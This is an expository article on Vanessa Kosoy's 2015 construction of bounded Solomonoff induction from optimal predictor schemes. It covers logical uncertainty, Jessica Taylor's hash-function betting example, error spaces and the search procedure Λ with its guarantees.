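# Bounded Solomonoff induction from optimal predictor schemes: Vanessa Kosoy's 2015 construction

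## Solomonoff induction and the trouble with limiting its computing time

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a method for predicting the next item in a sequence of data. It takes into account every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. In theory it predicts extremely well, but no computer can carry it out, so researchers have long looked for versions that work within a limit on computing time. Vanessa Kosoy posted one such version on 10 November 2015 on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for mathematical research on AI safety. She built it from her theory of "optimal predictor schemes", which treats the answer to a hard computation as uncertain.

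### The ideal predictor

Solomonoff induction treats every program for a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program, as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program of L bits gets the weight 2^(−L), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Programs with useless bits added at the end are not counted separately. If the data so far is a string of bits x, its prior probability M(x) is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then the ordinary conditional probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end.

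For example, suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 010101 followed by only ones. The shorter program has 2^5 = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the next bit is 0 with probability 32/33, about 97%. If the next bit is 0, the longer program drops out of the sum.

The guarantee on errors follows from the same sum. Suppose a program of L bits generates the data. It contributes 2^(−L) to M(x) however long x becomes, so M(x) never falls below that value. The product of the probabilities that the method gave to the observed bits is at least M(x). Each time the method gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, this product shrinks by at least half, so the method can make at most L such errors, even over an infinite sequence. A similar bound covers random data. If the bits come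 from a computable probability distribution, the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities have a finite sum over the infinite sequence, roughly proportional to the length of the shortest program for that distribution.

The argument needs the true source to have some positive weight, but the size of that weight matters little. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses this to argue against the common claim that the method vindicates Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. He attributes the good predictions to including every computable source in the mixture, and finds it unclear what the preference for short programs adds.

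To compute M(x) exactly, one would have to know which programs ever print x. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Running all programs in parallel gives a rising lower estimate of M(x), but one never learns how close the estimate is. A cleverer definition would not help, by an argument of the philosopher Hilary Putnam that Sterkenburg restates. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. The same argument applies to a predictor with a time limit, which fails on some sequence that takes only somewhat longer to compute. A bounded method can therefore aim, at most, to do as well as rivals under comparable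 limits.

### Charging for time

Earlier work mostly made the sum computable by penalising slow programs. The best-known example is the speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) derives it from the postulate that the total probability of all strings that no method can compute within time t should be at most inversely proportional to t. A program of L bits that takes t steps to print the data then gets the weight 2^(−2L)/t, up to a constant factor.

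When Kosoy wrote, nobody had shown how well the speed prior predicts, except on data drawn from a similar prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike gave the first general results in April 2016, in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, for a close variant with weights 2^(−L)/t. On a sequence that some program computes reasonably fast, the number of errors the variant makes grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. However, their method for computing the variant takes doubly exponential time, and they proved that neither prior is computable in polynomial time.

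A cruder approach keeps Solomonoff's weights and discards every program that exceeds a time limit. The method then requires less computation, but the limit also changes what it can learn, and ordinary probability theory has few tools for handling uncertainty that comes from limited computing time.

### Uncertainty about a computation

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) illustrates the problem with a bet. You see a car with the number plate 7614829. A friend, who is plainly guessing, claims that the number is composite and offers you odds of 10 to 1 against its being prime. You can't test whether it is prime in your head, but you can estimate the chance. Near a large number N, about one whole number in ln N is prime, so you start with 1/ln 7614829, or about 0.06. The number is odd, which doubles the chance. It is not divisible by 3, which multiplies the chance by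 3/2, or by 5, which multiplies it by 5/4. This gives about 22% (nearer 24% without rounding the 0.06). You accept the bet because the chance exceeds 1 in 11, the break-even point at those odds. You lose because the number is composite, the product of 271 and 28099.

The 22% was a sensible estimate even though you lost, because between a fifth and a quarter of the numbers of about this size that pass the same checks are prime. Classical probability theory would allow only 0 or 1 here, since it attributes all uncertainty to missing information and the digits on the plate already determine the answer. You were uncertain because you hadn't done the computation. Logical uncertainty is this kind of uncertainty, about a question whose answer follows from what you know but which you haven't computed.

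To compare such answers one needs a score, and the score should not reward exaggeration. Kosoy and Appel use squared error. Let the true answer be 1 for "prime" and 0 for "composite", let p be the frequency of primes among the numbers that look the same to you, and let q be the probability you report. Your average squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on your report, so the best choice is q = p. With p = 0.22, an honest report has an average squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.22 for a report of 0 ("composite") and 0.25 for a report of 0.5. The absolute difference between report and answer would not work as a score, because when p is below one half its average is smallest at q = 0, and a predictor trained on it would learn to report "composite" every time. Squared error also works for questions whose answers are numbers other than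 0 and 1, where the best report is the average answer.

How good a report can be depends on the computation allowed. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most k^c steps for some constant c, where k is the size of the question, such as its number of digits. Theorists use this as a rough standard for what is feasible. Looking for a factor by trying every candidate up to the square root is not polynomial, since every two extra digits multiply the work by about ten. (Primality does have a polynomial-time test, discovered in 2002, so a computer can check the number plate even though it is too hard to do mentally.) Quasi-polynomial time allows slightly more, at most 2 to the power (log k)^c steps. A polynomial k^a is the same as 2^(a log k), so the wider class in effect lets the exponent a grow slowly with k. For k = 1024 and c = 2 the limit is 2^100, which is enormous but far below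 the 2^1024 steps of an exponential search.

Advice, another kind of resource, is a short string that an algorithm is given rather than having to compute. It may depend on the size of the question and on how much computation is allowed, but not on the question itself. For number plates, it might be a few digits recording how common primes are at each length. The advice need not be computable. For example, one bit for each size k could record whether the k-th program ever halts, which no algorithm can work out in general. An algorithm with advice may therefore exist mathematically even if no one can write it down. A uniform algorithm uses no advice, so it can be written down and run.

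### Taylor's hash-function bet

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, described a simple game in which a time-limited Solomonoff predictor does worse than a much cruder strategy. Kosoy's November post includes an answer to this problem.

Taylor calls the general setting a betting environment. In round i the environment draws a hidden pair of strings (s1, s2) from a distribution the agent does not know. The agent sees s1, chooses an action, sees s2 and receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on both strings and the action. The action affects nothing but that reward, so to play well the agent only has to predict the next reward for each possible action.

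The agent uses the blunter kind of bounded Solomonoff induction. A hypothesis is a program that reads the history so far and returns a probability that the next bit is 1. Its prior weight is 2^(−length), and its score on a history is the product of the probabilities it assigned to the bits that occurred. The agent considers only programs that run in O(n²) time, meaning at most a constant times n² steps on a history of n bits. It forecasts observations and rewards under each action and usually takes the action with the highest expected reward. It sometimes acts at random, for example with probability 1/(i + 1) in round i, so that it never stops exploring entirely.

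The problem arises in an environment that uses a hash function, which is quick to compute and very slow to reverse. In round i, the hash function h maps i-bit strings to i-bit strings, and finding an input that gives a particular output takes on the order of 2^i steps. The environment picks s2 uniformly at random. With probability 0.9 it sets s1 = h(s2), and otherwise it picks s1 at random too. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 if h(s2) = s1 and 0 otherwise, which is 0.9 on average, so an agent that cannot reverse the hash should choose action 1 every time.

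After many rounds, the weight ends up on hypotheses that treat s1 as roughly uniform, because hashes of random strings look random. These hypotheses also predict the reward almost perfectly once the history contains both strings and the action, because computing h forwards is easy. A hypothesis that lacks either feature is eventually outweighed by a slightly longer variant that has it, since the variant's advantage in score grows without limit while the penalty for its extra length is fixed.

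The remaining step is to forecast s2 after s1 has appeared. The right forecast puts about 90% of the probability on strings that hash to s1, and a program would have to find such a string to produce that forecast bit by bit. It has far too little time to do so. By round 100 the history is some ten thousand bits long, so n² is about 10^8, while reversing the hash takes on the order of 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. The winning hypotheses therefore spread their forecast over the possible values of s2, and only an exponentially small share of the probability falls on strings with h(s2) = s1. When the agent averages the reward over that forecast, action 1 appears to have almost no value, so the agent takes action 0 and goes on losing 0.4 a round.

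Exploration does not help the agent. In the random rounds it tries action 1 and collects a reward nine times out of ten, but by the time the reward arrives, s2 is already in the history and every good hypothesis has computed the reward from it. These hypotheses therefore already explain all the observed rewards. Solomonoff induction without a time limit would not have this problem, because it could find the matching strings. The same bounded agent would also do better if it ignored s2, because it would notice that action 1 earns a reward about 90% of the time and keep choosing it.

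Taylor was interested in the more general problem of an agent that shares its world with something that computes better than it does, such as a machine that reverses hashes. The agent has to judge how well things will turn out without being able to work out what the machine will do.

The undated post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a similar game aimed at AIXI-tl, a time-limited version of AIXI, the theoretical agent that chooses its actions using Solomonoff induction. AIXI-tl relies on provable lower bounds on its reward and cannot prove that the string in front of it is a valid hash. According to the post, it therefore treats the present round as unlike all earlier ones and never learns to press the button that gives the reward. This case is weaker than Taylor's because the argument is informal and a commenter disputed it, saying that the hash has no bearing on the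 reward.

### Predicting the reward first

Readers of Taylor's example soon proposed a repair. One pointed out that the problem arises because the agent predicts s2 before the reward. If it predicted the reward first, it would arrive at 0.9 from the record of past rounds, and its later failure to reverse the hash would do no harm. Another reader attributed the problem to the difference between checking a candidate for s2 and finding one. It is easy to check whether a given string deserves a high probability but hard to find one that does, and nearly all of the expected reward comes from that one string. This reader also recommended using the predictor to predict the reward directly.

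Computer scientists have since made the gap precise. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) constructs a single distribution that covers, in a certain sense, every process that a program can simulate within a given polynomial time. One can efficiently draw a complete history from this distribution, but if one-way functions exist, one cannot efficiently draw a continuation of a history already seen. One-way functions are, like the hash, easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe that they exist. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) presents a theorem that if one could efficiently estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit, efficient prediction in Solomonoff's style would become possible.

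Taylor accepted that the gap was part of the problem and that predicting rewards directly seemed to fix this game. She was unsure how to score hypotheses that assign probabilities to whole observations instead of to one bit at a time, because it would be hard to compute the probability they assign to the data. She also did not know whether the fix would work in other environments. In a betting environment, only one number matters, and the agent receives it immediately. When an agent's actions change what it will see later, it has to plan through observations it cannot forecast, and there may be no convenient quantity to predict first.

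Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on logical uncertainty, had published an example on 22 July 2015 that gives some support to that doubt, because it involves no reward. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) starts from a function f whose value f(n) takes 2^n steps to compute and which, to anyone with less time, looks like a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time. Each even-numbered bit of the sequence is the value of f at that position. Bit 2k + 1 is 1 if exactly one of f(2k + 1) and f(10^k) is 1. A predictor with too little time to compute these bits should predict a 1 with probability 1/3 at even positions and 4/9 at odd ones.

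The time-limited Solomonoff method that he tests favours programs whose guesses match the sequence, which makes it predict badly at positions 10, 100, 1000 and so on. By position 10^k, a program has already guessed bit 2k + 1 and has enough time to compute f(2k + 1). Together, the guess and the computed value imply a value for the new bit, provided that the guess was right. A program that prints the implied value is right about both bits or wrong about both, so it matches the whole sequence more often than a program that guesses the new bit afresh, and in the long run it receives all the weight. The method's probability for a 1 at these positions therefore switches between 4/9 and 5/9 and does not converge to 1/3. The agent cannot avoid this problem by asking for something else first, because the bit itself is what it has to predict.

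## Optimal predictor schemes, developed in 2015

Kosoy's theory turns the number-plate bet into a mathematical definition. It specifies which questions might come up, how much computation an estimate may use and when no better estimate is available. She worked it out in a series of forum posts in 2015. (The forum now shows a date in March 2016 for the post that limits advice to logarithmic length, but her posts from the autumn of 2015 already rely on that limit, so the date must reflect a later edit.)

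### Problems, predictors and rivals

A distributional estimation problem is a pair (f, μ). The function f assigns each question x, written as a string of bits, an answer between 0 and 1, and it need not be computable. For each size k, μ^k is a probability distribution over questions. For example, μ^k might pick a k-digit number at random, with f(x) = 1 if x is prime and 0 otherwise. The distribution matters because we can't judge an estimation method by a single question.

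A predictor scheme P estimates f(x) from five inputs: the size k, a computing budget j, the question x, random coin tosses and a piece of advice. Its running time and number of coin tosses must stay below some polynomial in k and j. The advice can be no longer than a constant plus fixed multiples of log k and log j (base 2). With k and j both around 1,000, each logarithm is about 10, so the advice might have room for a short program but not for a long table of answers. Kosoy first allowed advice of polynomial length. The shorter limit matters because there are only about j strings of length log j, so an algorithm can try them all in polynomial time.

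P is an optimal predictor scheme if, for every rival predictor scheme Q,

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + δ(k, j).

Here E averages over the questions drawn from μ^k and over the coin tosses, and δ is some function from an error space Δ, the set of functions that count as negligibly small. The comparison has to allow the error δ because a rival can always store the right answers to a few questions. The function δ may differ from rival to rival.

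The definition is demanding because no single polynomial limits the running time of all the rivals. P might take j² steps, yet it must do about as well as rivals that take j^10 or j^100 steps. Whether any scheme can do this depends on which errors count as negligible.

### An optimal estimate can be uninformative

P only has to do as well as competing predictors, so if all of them do badly, P can be optimal and still be uninformative. Kosoy and Appel prove this for an example from cryptography. Let g be a one-way function that never sends two inputs to the same output. Draw two random k-bit strings, x and r, and give the predictor only g(x) and r. It has to predict a bit that is 1 if x and r both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. For example, 1011 and 0110 share a 1 only in the third position, so the bit is 1.

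g(x) determines x, so the predictor has all the information it needs. But x is hard to recover from g(x), and a theorem in cryptography shows that no efficient algorithm can guess this bit noticeably better than a coin toss. Cryptographers call such a bit a hard-core bit of the function.

No efficient rival can improve on the constant estimate 1/2 by more than a negligible amount. The constant estimate has a squared error of 1/4 on every question. Suppose an efficient rival Q had a mean squared error of 0.24. You could turn its estimates into guesses by answering 1 with probability Q and 0 otherwise. Your chance of being wrong would be the average distance between Q and the true answer, which is at most √0.24, or about 0.49. You would then be right at least 51% of the time, and a lasting advantage like that would contradict the theorem.

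This result assumes running time polynomial in k alone. With a separate budget j, a scheme can try every x once j reaches about 2^k, so an optimal scheme must predict something other than 1/2 when its budget is large enough to invert g.

### Which errors are negligible

Cryptographers usually call an error negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/k^n for every n. Kosoy began with that standard and found it too strict. In *Quasi optimal predictors*, an earlier post, she changes the hard-core example so that the length of x is random, with every length below k equally likely. An algorithm that takes k^c steps can then solve the shortest cases, up to a length of about c log k, by trying every x. For k = 1024, raising c by 1 lets the algorithm solve ten more of the 1,024 lengths and lowers the mean squared error by about 0.0024. This gain goes to zero as k grows, but not faster than every power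 of 1/k. A predictor with a larger exponent can therefore always beat the current one by a non-negligible amount, and Kosoy states that no optimal predictor exists in this case. She called a predictor quasi-optimal if the advantage of any rival tends to zero, and the constant 1/2 meets this weaker condition.

She added the budget j and averaged the error over it to cover arbitrary problems. She defines an error space in general as a set of bounded functions that contains the sum of any two members, every positive power of a member and every function smaller than a member. It must also contain at least one function that shrinks no faster than exponentially in some polynomial. *Optimal predictor schemes*, which introduces this framework, defines the error space Δ²avg. A function δ(k, j) belongs to it if its average over budgets j goes to zero as k grows. The budgets run from 2 up to a bound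 that grows faster than any quasi-polynomial, and the condition must hold for every such bound.

The average gives budget j the weight log log(j + 1) − log log j, so it is uniform in log log j. Budgets from 4 to 16 therefore get the same total weight as budgets from 2^512 to 2^1024, whereas an ordinary average up to 2^1024 would give half its weight to budgets above 2^1023.

Squaring a budget doubles its logarithm and so adds 1 to log log j. Between 4 and 2^1024, log log j runs from 1 to 10, a range of 9. Now take a predictor whose mean squared error never exceeds 0.25 and falls as the budget grows. Starting from a budget of 4, you can square it nine times before reaching 2^1024:

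4, 16, 256, 65,536, 2^32, 2^64, 2^128, 2^256, 2^512, 2^1024.

The nine improvements add up to at most 0.25, so on average squaring the budget improves the error by at most 0.25/9, or about 0.028. The same bound holds for the average over all budgets in the range. A single squaring may produce the whole improvement, perhaps by giving an algorithm enough time to finish, and then the others produce none. If the range extended to 2^(2^100), the average improvement would be at most 0.25/99, or about 0.0025.

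Raising the budget to any fixed power m also adds only log m to log log j. A rival's running time may contain a factor such as k^n, which can shift log log j by about log log k. The bound on budgets therefore has to lie above every quasi-polynomial. If the bound were 2^((log k)^c) for a fixed c, log log j would range over about c log log k, and the shift would always take up about 1/c of that range. If c grows with k, however slowly, that fraction goes to zero. A polynomial gain in resources then averages out, so a scheme that needs a polynomially larger budget to match a rival still counts as matching it.

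Kosoy (2015), in *Improved error space for universal optimal predictor schemes*, tightened the requirement by using a smaller error space, Δ²ll. This space uses the same weights and the bound 2^((log k)^φ(k)), where φ is a growing function. The average error must now shrink at least as fast as some positive power of 1/φ(k). Fewer shortfalls count as negligible, so optimality with respect to Δ²ll is stronger. The improvement is modest because φ may grow extremely slowly.

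Because errors are averaged over budgets, the theory describes how a scheme does across most budgets on the log-log scale but guarantees nothing at any particular one. A commenter on *Optimal predictor schemes* asked how quickly the budget has to grow with k for the error to vanish, that is, for which functions g the value δ(k, g(k)) goes to zero for every δ in Δ²avg. Kosoy replied that there are none. For any g, the δ that equals 1 when j = g(k) and 0 otherwise counts as negligible, because one budget has almost no weight in a growing range, yet this δ is as large as possible at the chosen budget.

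In the same reply, Kosoy thought polynomial bounds could probably replace quasi-polynomial ones, given extra assumptions about the model of computation. She also pointed out that bounds just above quasi-polynomial are still far from exponential. An endless series of classes lies between the two, such as 2^(2^((log log k)^c)).

### The best advice

With these error spaces, every distributional estimation problem has an optimal predictor scheme. In Kosoy's construction, the advice for each k and j is a program. Among all programs of at most log j bits, it is the one whose output has the smallest mean squared error when run for j steps on questions from μ^k. To answer a question, the scheme runs this program for j steps and reports the output.

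For given k and j, a single program can contain any rival Q's code, its advice and the values of k and j. The program's length is at most a constant plus multiples of log k and log j, so at some polynomial budget p(k, j) it fits within the length limit and has enough time to run. At that budget, the best program on the list does at least as well as Q did at budget j. The log-log average then makes the difference between j and p(k, j) negligible.

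The construction can't be run as an algorithm because it doesn't say how to find the best program. Comparing programs by their true error requires the values of f, which are what you wanted to estimate. Where the advice is computable, Kosoy and Appel suggest thinking of it as preparation that takes a lot of computation but makes later answers quick. The theorem holds for every f because it doesn't count the computation needed for that preparation.

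If some algorithm solves a yes-or-no problem in quasi-polynomial time, with a chance of error that goes to zero, then an optimal predictor scheme's error on that problem is negligible. Any substantial uncertainty the theory captures therefore comes from questions that need more than quasi-polynomial time.

### A search that needs no advice

You can find a good program for a problem by testing if you can efficiently produce random questions together with their answers, even if you can't answer a given question. With the hard-core bit, for example, you choose x and r first, which makes the answer easy to work out, and then compute g(x) to complete the question. Kosoy calls a problem generatable if an efficient procedure produces questions with nearly the right distribution and answers with a nearly vanishing mean squared error.

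For these problems she describes a search procedure, Λ. Given a question x of size k and a budget j, it works as follows.

1. List the first j bit strings, shortest first, and treat each as a program.
2. For each program, generate jk random questions with their answers. Run the program on each question for j steps, with fresh coin tosses, and record the squared difference between its output and the answer.
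3. Average these squared differences to get the program's score.
4. Take the program with the lowest score, run it on x for j steps and report the output.

The first j strings are roughly the programs of up to log j bits, which are also the candidates for the advice in the existence theorem. Λ replaces the unknown best program with the one that does best in the tests. Kosoy proved that Λ is an optimal predictor scheme for every generatable problem. Λ uses no advice if the procedure that generates the questions uses none.

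The approach resembles Levin's universal search, which solves problems with checkable solutions by running all programs side by side. In a comment on *Quasi optimal predictors*, Kosoy had predicted that such a construction would be valid in theory but "highly inefficient in practice". With k = 10 and j = 1,000, Λ runs 1,000 programs on 10,000 questions each, for up to 1,000 steps per question, a total of up to ten billion steps. The tests measure each program's error to within about 0.01, but none of the programs is longer than nine bits. Including every 100-bit program would require a j of about 2.5 × 10^30.

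Kosoy and Appel very roughly compare the problems covered to NP ∩ coNP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose answers, whether yes or no, have short, easily checked proofs. The coin tosses that produced a question together with its answer serve as the proof. Kosoy's post originally gave examples of generatable problems, but she later deleted them as wrong, explaining that they fitted only a weaker notion. She thought this weaker notion would also allow an optimal scheme without advice. *Bounded Solomonoff induction using optimal predictor schemes*, the November post, extended the search to weak generators, whose sample answers only have to be right on average for each question.

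Some problems have no optimal scheme without advice. Suppose the answer to every question of size k is 1 if the k-th program halts and 0 if it never does. An optimal predictor without advice must do nearly as well as both the algorithm that always answers 0 and the one that always answers 1. For each k, one of these is exactly right, so the predictor would have to be nearly right for all large k. Rounding its estimates would then determine which programs halt, and no algorithm can do that.

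### Estimates that behave like probabilities

An optimal estimate makes errors that no efficient algorithm can detect and correct. Suppose that an efficient algorithm S tended to be high where P is too high and low where P is too low, so that E[(P − f)S] was positive. A rival could then subtract a small multiple t of S from P, and its error would be

E[(P − tS − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] − 2t E[(P − f)S] + t² E[S²].

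With the best choice of t, the rival's error is lower than P's by E[(P − f)S]²/E[S²]. Since P is optimal, this difference must be negligible, so E[(P − f)S]² is negligible for any bounded S. Its square root is also negligible because an error space contains the powers of its members. The rival needs the value of t, but it can store a rounded value in its advice.

Calibration follows if S is 1 on the questions where P's estimate lies in a certain range and 0 elsewhere. Of the number plates that P gives a 20% to 25% chance of being prime, between 20% and 25% must actually be prime, up to a small error. Suppose that a tenth of all questions fall in the range and P's estimates for them are too low by 0.2 on average. A rival that adds 0.2 to those estimates lowers the overall mean squared error by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004, and an improvement of that size can't persist if P is optimal. The guarantee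 is weaker for a range that contains very few questions, because correcting a bias there would hardly change the overall error.

Probabilities of mutually exclusive events also add up. If P₁ is optimal for "x is prime" and P₂ is optimal for "x is the product of exactly two primes", then P₁ + P₂, capped at 1, is optimal for "x has one or two prime factors". The error of P₁ + P₂ is the sum of the errors of P₁ and P₂, so if no efficient algorithm can predict either error, none can predict their sum.

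There are two natural ways to estimate the probability of C given D. You can divide the estimated probability of "C and D" by that of D, so that estimates of 0.1 and 0.5 give 0.2, or you can estimate C directly on questions drawn only from those where D holds. Kosoy showed that the two methods agree up to a negligible error if the probability of D stays above some fixed positive number. Kosoy and Appel show that conditional estimates can make sense even for questions where D is false. If the estimated probability of D never gets too close to zero, any two optimal estimates of C given D also nearly agree, on average, over all the questions. One can then ask what would follow from a false mathematical statement, as long as it is hard to tell that it is false. In classical logic this question has no useful answer, because everything follows from a contradiction.

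The probability that two independent events both occur is the product of their probabilities. With polynomial advice, Kosoy could likewise multiply the estimates for two separately drawn questions without further conditions. The proof fixes one of the questions and stores it in the advice. Logarithmic advice is too short for that, so her later theorem requires that an algorithm can efficiently generate one of the questions with its answer and sample the other.

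The optimal estimate is also essentially unique. Suppose that two optimal schemes always differed by 0.2 on the same problem. The average of their two estimates would have a mean squared error 0.2²/4 = 0.01 lower than the average of their errors. At least one of the schemes would therefore have an error at least 0.01 higher than this new estimate, so it would not be optimal. In general, the mean squared difference between two optimal schemes must be negligible. For the same reason, if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the answers from tosses of a biased coin, every optimal scheme must nearly always report the coin's bias, as Kosoy proved in *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test*. Uniqueness holds only on average over questions and budgets, so two optimal schemes can still give quite different probabilities that a particular number, such as 7614829, is prime.

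## The construction of November 2015 and what it guarantees

Kosoy treats prediction as a distributional estimation problem. A question x is the first k bits of some data, and the answer f(x) is the probability that the next bit is 1. If an efficient procedure can produce such questions with sample answers, the search Λ can find a good predictor by testing programs on them. As in Solomonoff induction, the data come from random programs, but each program runs for a limited time.

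### Answers that are right on average

You can easily produce a question by running a random program and keeping the first k bits of its output, x. The next bit serves as the sample answer. That bit is 0 or 1, but the correct answer is a probability. Suppose that 70% of runs that begin with x continue with a 1. The sample answer is then off by 0.3 in 70% of cases and by 0.7 in the rest, so its mean squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. More computing time does not reduce this error, so the procedure fails Kosoy's original definition of a generator. You also can't find the 70% by counting how runs that begin with x continue, because a long x will almost never come up twice.

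A weak generator is an efficient procedure that produces pairs (x, t). The distribution of x must match μ^k up to a negligible error, and while t may differ from f(x) in any single pair, the average of t over pairs with the same x must match f(x) up to a negligible mean squared error. The procedure may depend on the computing budget j as well as on k. *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice*, which introduced generators, had them depend on k alone.

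The answers only need to have the right average because their noise adds the same amount to every program's expected score, up to a negligible error, as in the number-plate bet. In the example, a program that reports 0.7 scores 0.21 and one that reports 0.5 scores 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the second program's true squared error, so the tests still rank the programs correctly.

A weak generator provides less information than an ordinary one. An ordinary generator's sample answers are close to f(x), so squaring them gives sample answers for f(x)². But squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it, so the weak generator's bits in the example still average 0.7 after squaring, not 0.49. Kosoy therefore says a weak generator gives only a "logical expectation value", while an ordinary generator gives a whole probability distribution. Kosoy and Appel later made the weaker notion their standard one.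 They compare it to an exam in which the examiner knows answers that the student cannot easily find.

### A prior over programs and running times

Kosoy's prior starts with a random number n, which sets the length of the program, the number of coin tosses it may use and the number of steps it may run. The distribution of n depends on k:

Pr[n ≥ j] = min(log log(k + 3) / log log(j + 3), 1).

After drawing n, you draw n random bits for the program and another n for its coin tosses. You run the program for n steps and keep the first k bits of its output. If it has printed fewer than k bits, the result is ⊥, a special symbol meaning "too short".

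Short programs still get more weight. If the encoding marks where each program ends, a fraction 2^(−L) of all n-bit strings begins with any given L-bit program, and the computer ignores the remaining bits. The program therefore has weight 2^(−L), as in Solomonoff induction.

The distribution of n falls off unusually slowly. With logarithms in base 2 and k = 13, the numerator is log log 16 = 2. The probability that n ≥ j is one half when log log(j + 3) = 4, so half the weight lies on n ≥ 65,533. A quarter of the total weight lies on n ≥ 2^256 − 3, which is more than 10^77.

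This keeps slow sources in the mixture. Suppose that a source needs 2^((log k)^c) steps to print k bits. The chance that n is at least that large is about

log log k / (c log log k) = 1/c,

which does not shrink as the data grow. For k = 1024 and c = 2, the source needs 2^100 steps, and n allows that many half the time. For a source that runs in polynomial time, the chance approaches 1. For one that needs 2^k steps, it is about a third at k = 1024 and goes to zero as k grows. The mixture therefore retains every quasi-polynomial-time source with a roughly constant weight, much as Solomonoff induction retains every computable one.

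No efficient procedure can run a program for 2^256 steps, so the sampler cuts n off at max(k, j). It draws n from the part of the distribution below that limit, runs the random program for n steps and produces a pair:

- If the output has fewer than k bits, the pair is (⊥, 0).
- If the output has more than k bits and the next bit is 1, the pair consists of the first k bits and the answer 1.
- In all other cases, the pair consists of the first k bits and the answer 0.

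A second version estimates the probability that the next bit is 0. The two probabilities can add up to less than 1, because a program's output may end after exactly k bits. The sampler runs in time polynomial in k and j and needs no advice.

The cut-off causes an error of the order of log log(k + 3)/log log(j + 3), the weight of the missing part. Kosoy defines a new error space, Δ²sqp, to show that this error is negligible. For δ(k, j) to belong to this space, its largest value over all budgets j of at least 2^((log k)^φ(k)) must shrink at least as fast as some positive power of 1/φ(k), for every growing function φ. The missing weight meets this condition because it is at most about 1/φ(k) at those budgets. It might not have done so if the distribution had fallen off more slowly, but a much faster fall-off would have lost the slower sources.

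Δ²sqp is smaller than Δ²ll, the space Kosoy introduced in September, because its definition does not average over budgets. An error that is large only at a few scattered budgets can belong to Δ²ll, but Δ²sqp excludes it if those budgets are high enough.

### Optimality for the mixture

By Kosoy's Theorem 1, if a problem has a weak generator with errors in Δ²sqp, then Λ, supplied with that generator, is an optimal predictor scheme with respect to Δ²ll. The sampler above is such a generator, so Λ is optimal for predicting data drawn from the mixture. Like the sampler, Λ needs no advice.

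Λ generates many imaginary histories of length k, finds the program that predicts best across them, and runs that program on the real history. Unlike ordinary Solomonoff induction, it does not use the real data to reweight hypotheses, so any learning from that data, such as counting how often a 1 has followed a 0, has to happen inside the chosen program.

The proof compares Λ with an arbitrary rival Q. As in the existence theorem, Λ's list at some polynomial budget p(k, j) includes a program that copies Q at budget j. At any budget N ≥ p(k, j), Λ tests N programs, with N² test runs for each (the earlier version used Nk).

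Each test gives a squared difference between 0 and 1, so the average of N² tests has a standard deviation of at most 1/N. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a deviation larger than d is at most the squared standard deviation divided by d². With d = N^(−1/2), this bound is at most 1/N, so the program that copies Q has at most a 1/N chance of scoring more than N^(−1/2) worse than expected.

Λ could also choose a bad program that scored well by luck. For a single program, the chance of scoring better than expected by more than N^(−1/4) is at most N^(−3/2). There are N programs, so by a union bound, the chance that any of them does so is at most N^(−1/2). This step is the reason for the larger number of tests, because with only Nk tests per program, the bound would shrink with k but not with N.

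If neither accident happens, the chosen program's true error exceeds Q's by at most N^(−1/2) + N^(−1/4), plus the sampler's error. If one does happen, the error is still at most 1, which adds no more than 1/N + N^(−1/2) on average. The total excess is at most

N^(−1) + 2N^(−1/2) + N^(−1/4)

plus twice a bound on the sampler's error. The log-log averaging then removes the difference between the budgets j and N.

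This last step is why the sampler's errors must belong to the smaller space. The proof needs a bound that holds at every budget from p(k, j) upwards, so it replaces the sampler's error at j with the largest error at any budget of j or more. An error that is negligible in Δ²sqp remains negligible after this replacement, but one that is negligible in Δ²ll may not, because a large error at a single budget far above j raises the maximum for every budget below it.

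| Budget N | Excess error before the sampler's share | Steps spent running programs | Longest programs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | about 0.12 | up to 10^16 | 13 bits |
| 10^8 | about 0.01 | up to 10^32 | 26 bits |

For comparison, a predictor that always reports 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25. Λ takes up to N^4 steps because it runs N programs N² times each, for up to N steps per run. At a billion billion steps a second, 10^32 steps would take about three million years. A 26-bit program can also express very little.

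The sampler's error further weakens the guarantee. For k = 13, the missing part of the prior has a weight of about 0.54 at a budget of 10^4 and 0.42 at 10^8. Reducing that weight to 0.1 would take a budget of about 2^(2^20), a number with more than 300,000 digits. The actual error may be much smaller, since a program that has already printed k bits won't change them if it runs longer, but the proof doesn't use this. The theorem is about the limit and gives no useful assurance at any budget a computer could reach.

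Kosoy and Appel later reduced the number of tests by replacing Chebyshev's inequality with Hoeffding's, which gives a much smaller bound on the probability of large deviations. At a budget of 10^4, their version needs 338 tests per program instead of 100 million. But their bound on the excess error shrinks only as 1/√(log N) and is above 0.5 at that budget, so it too matters only in the limit.

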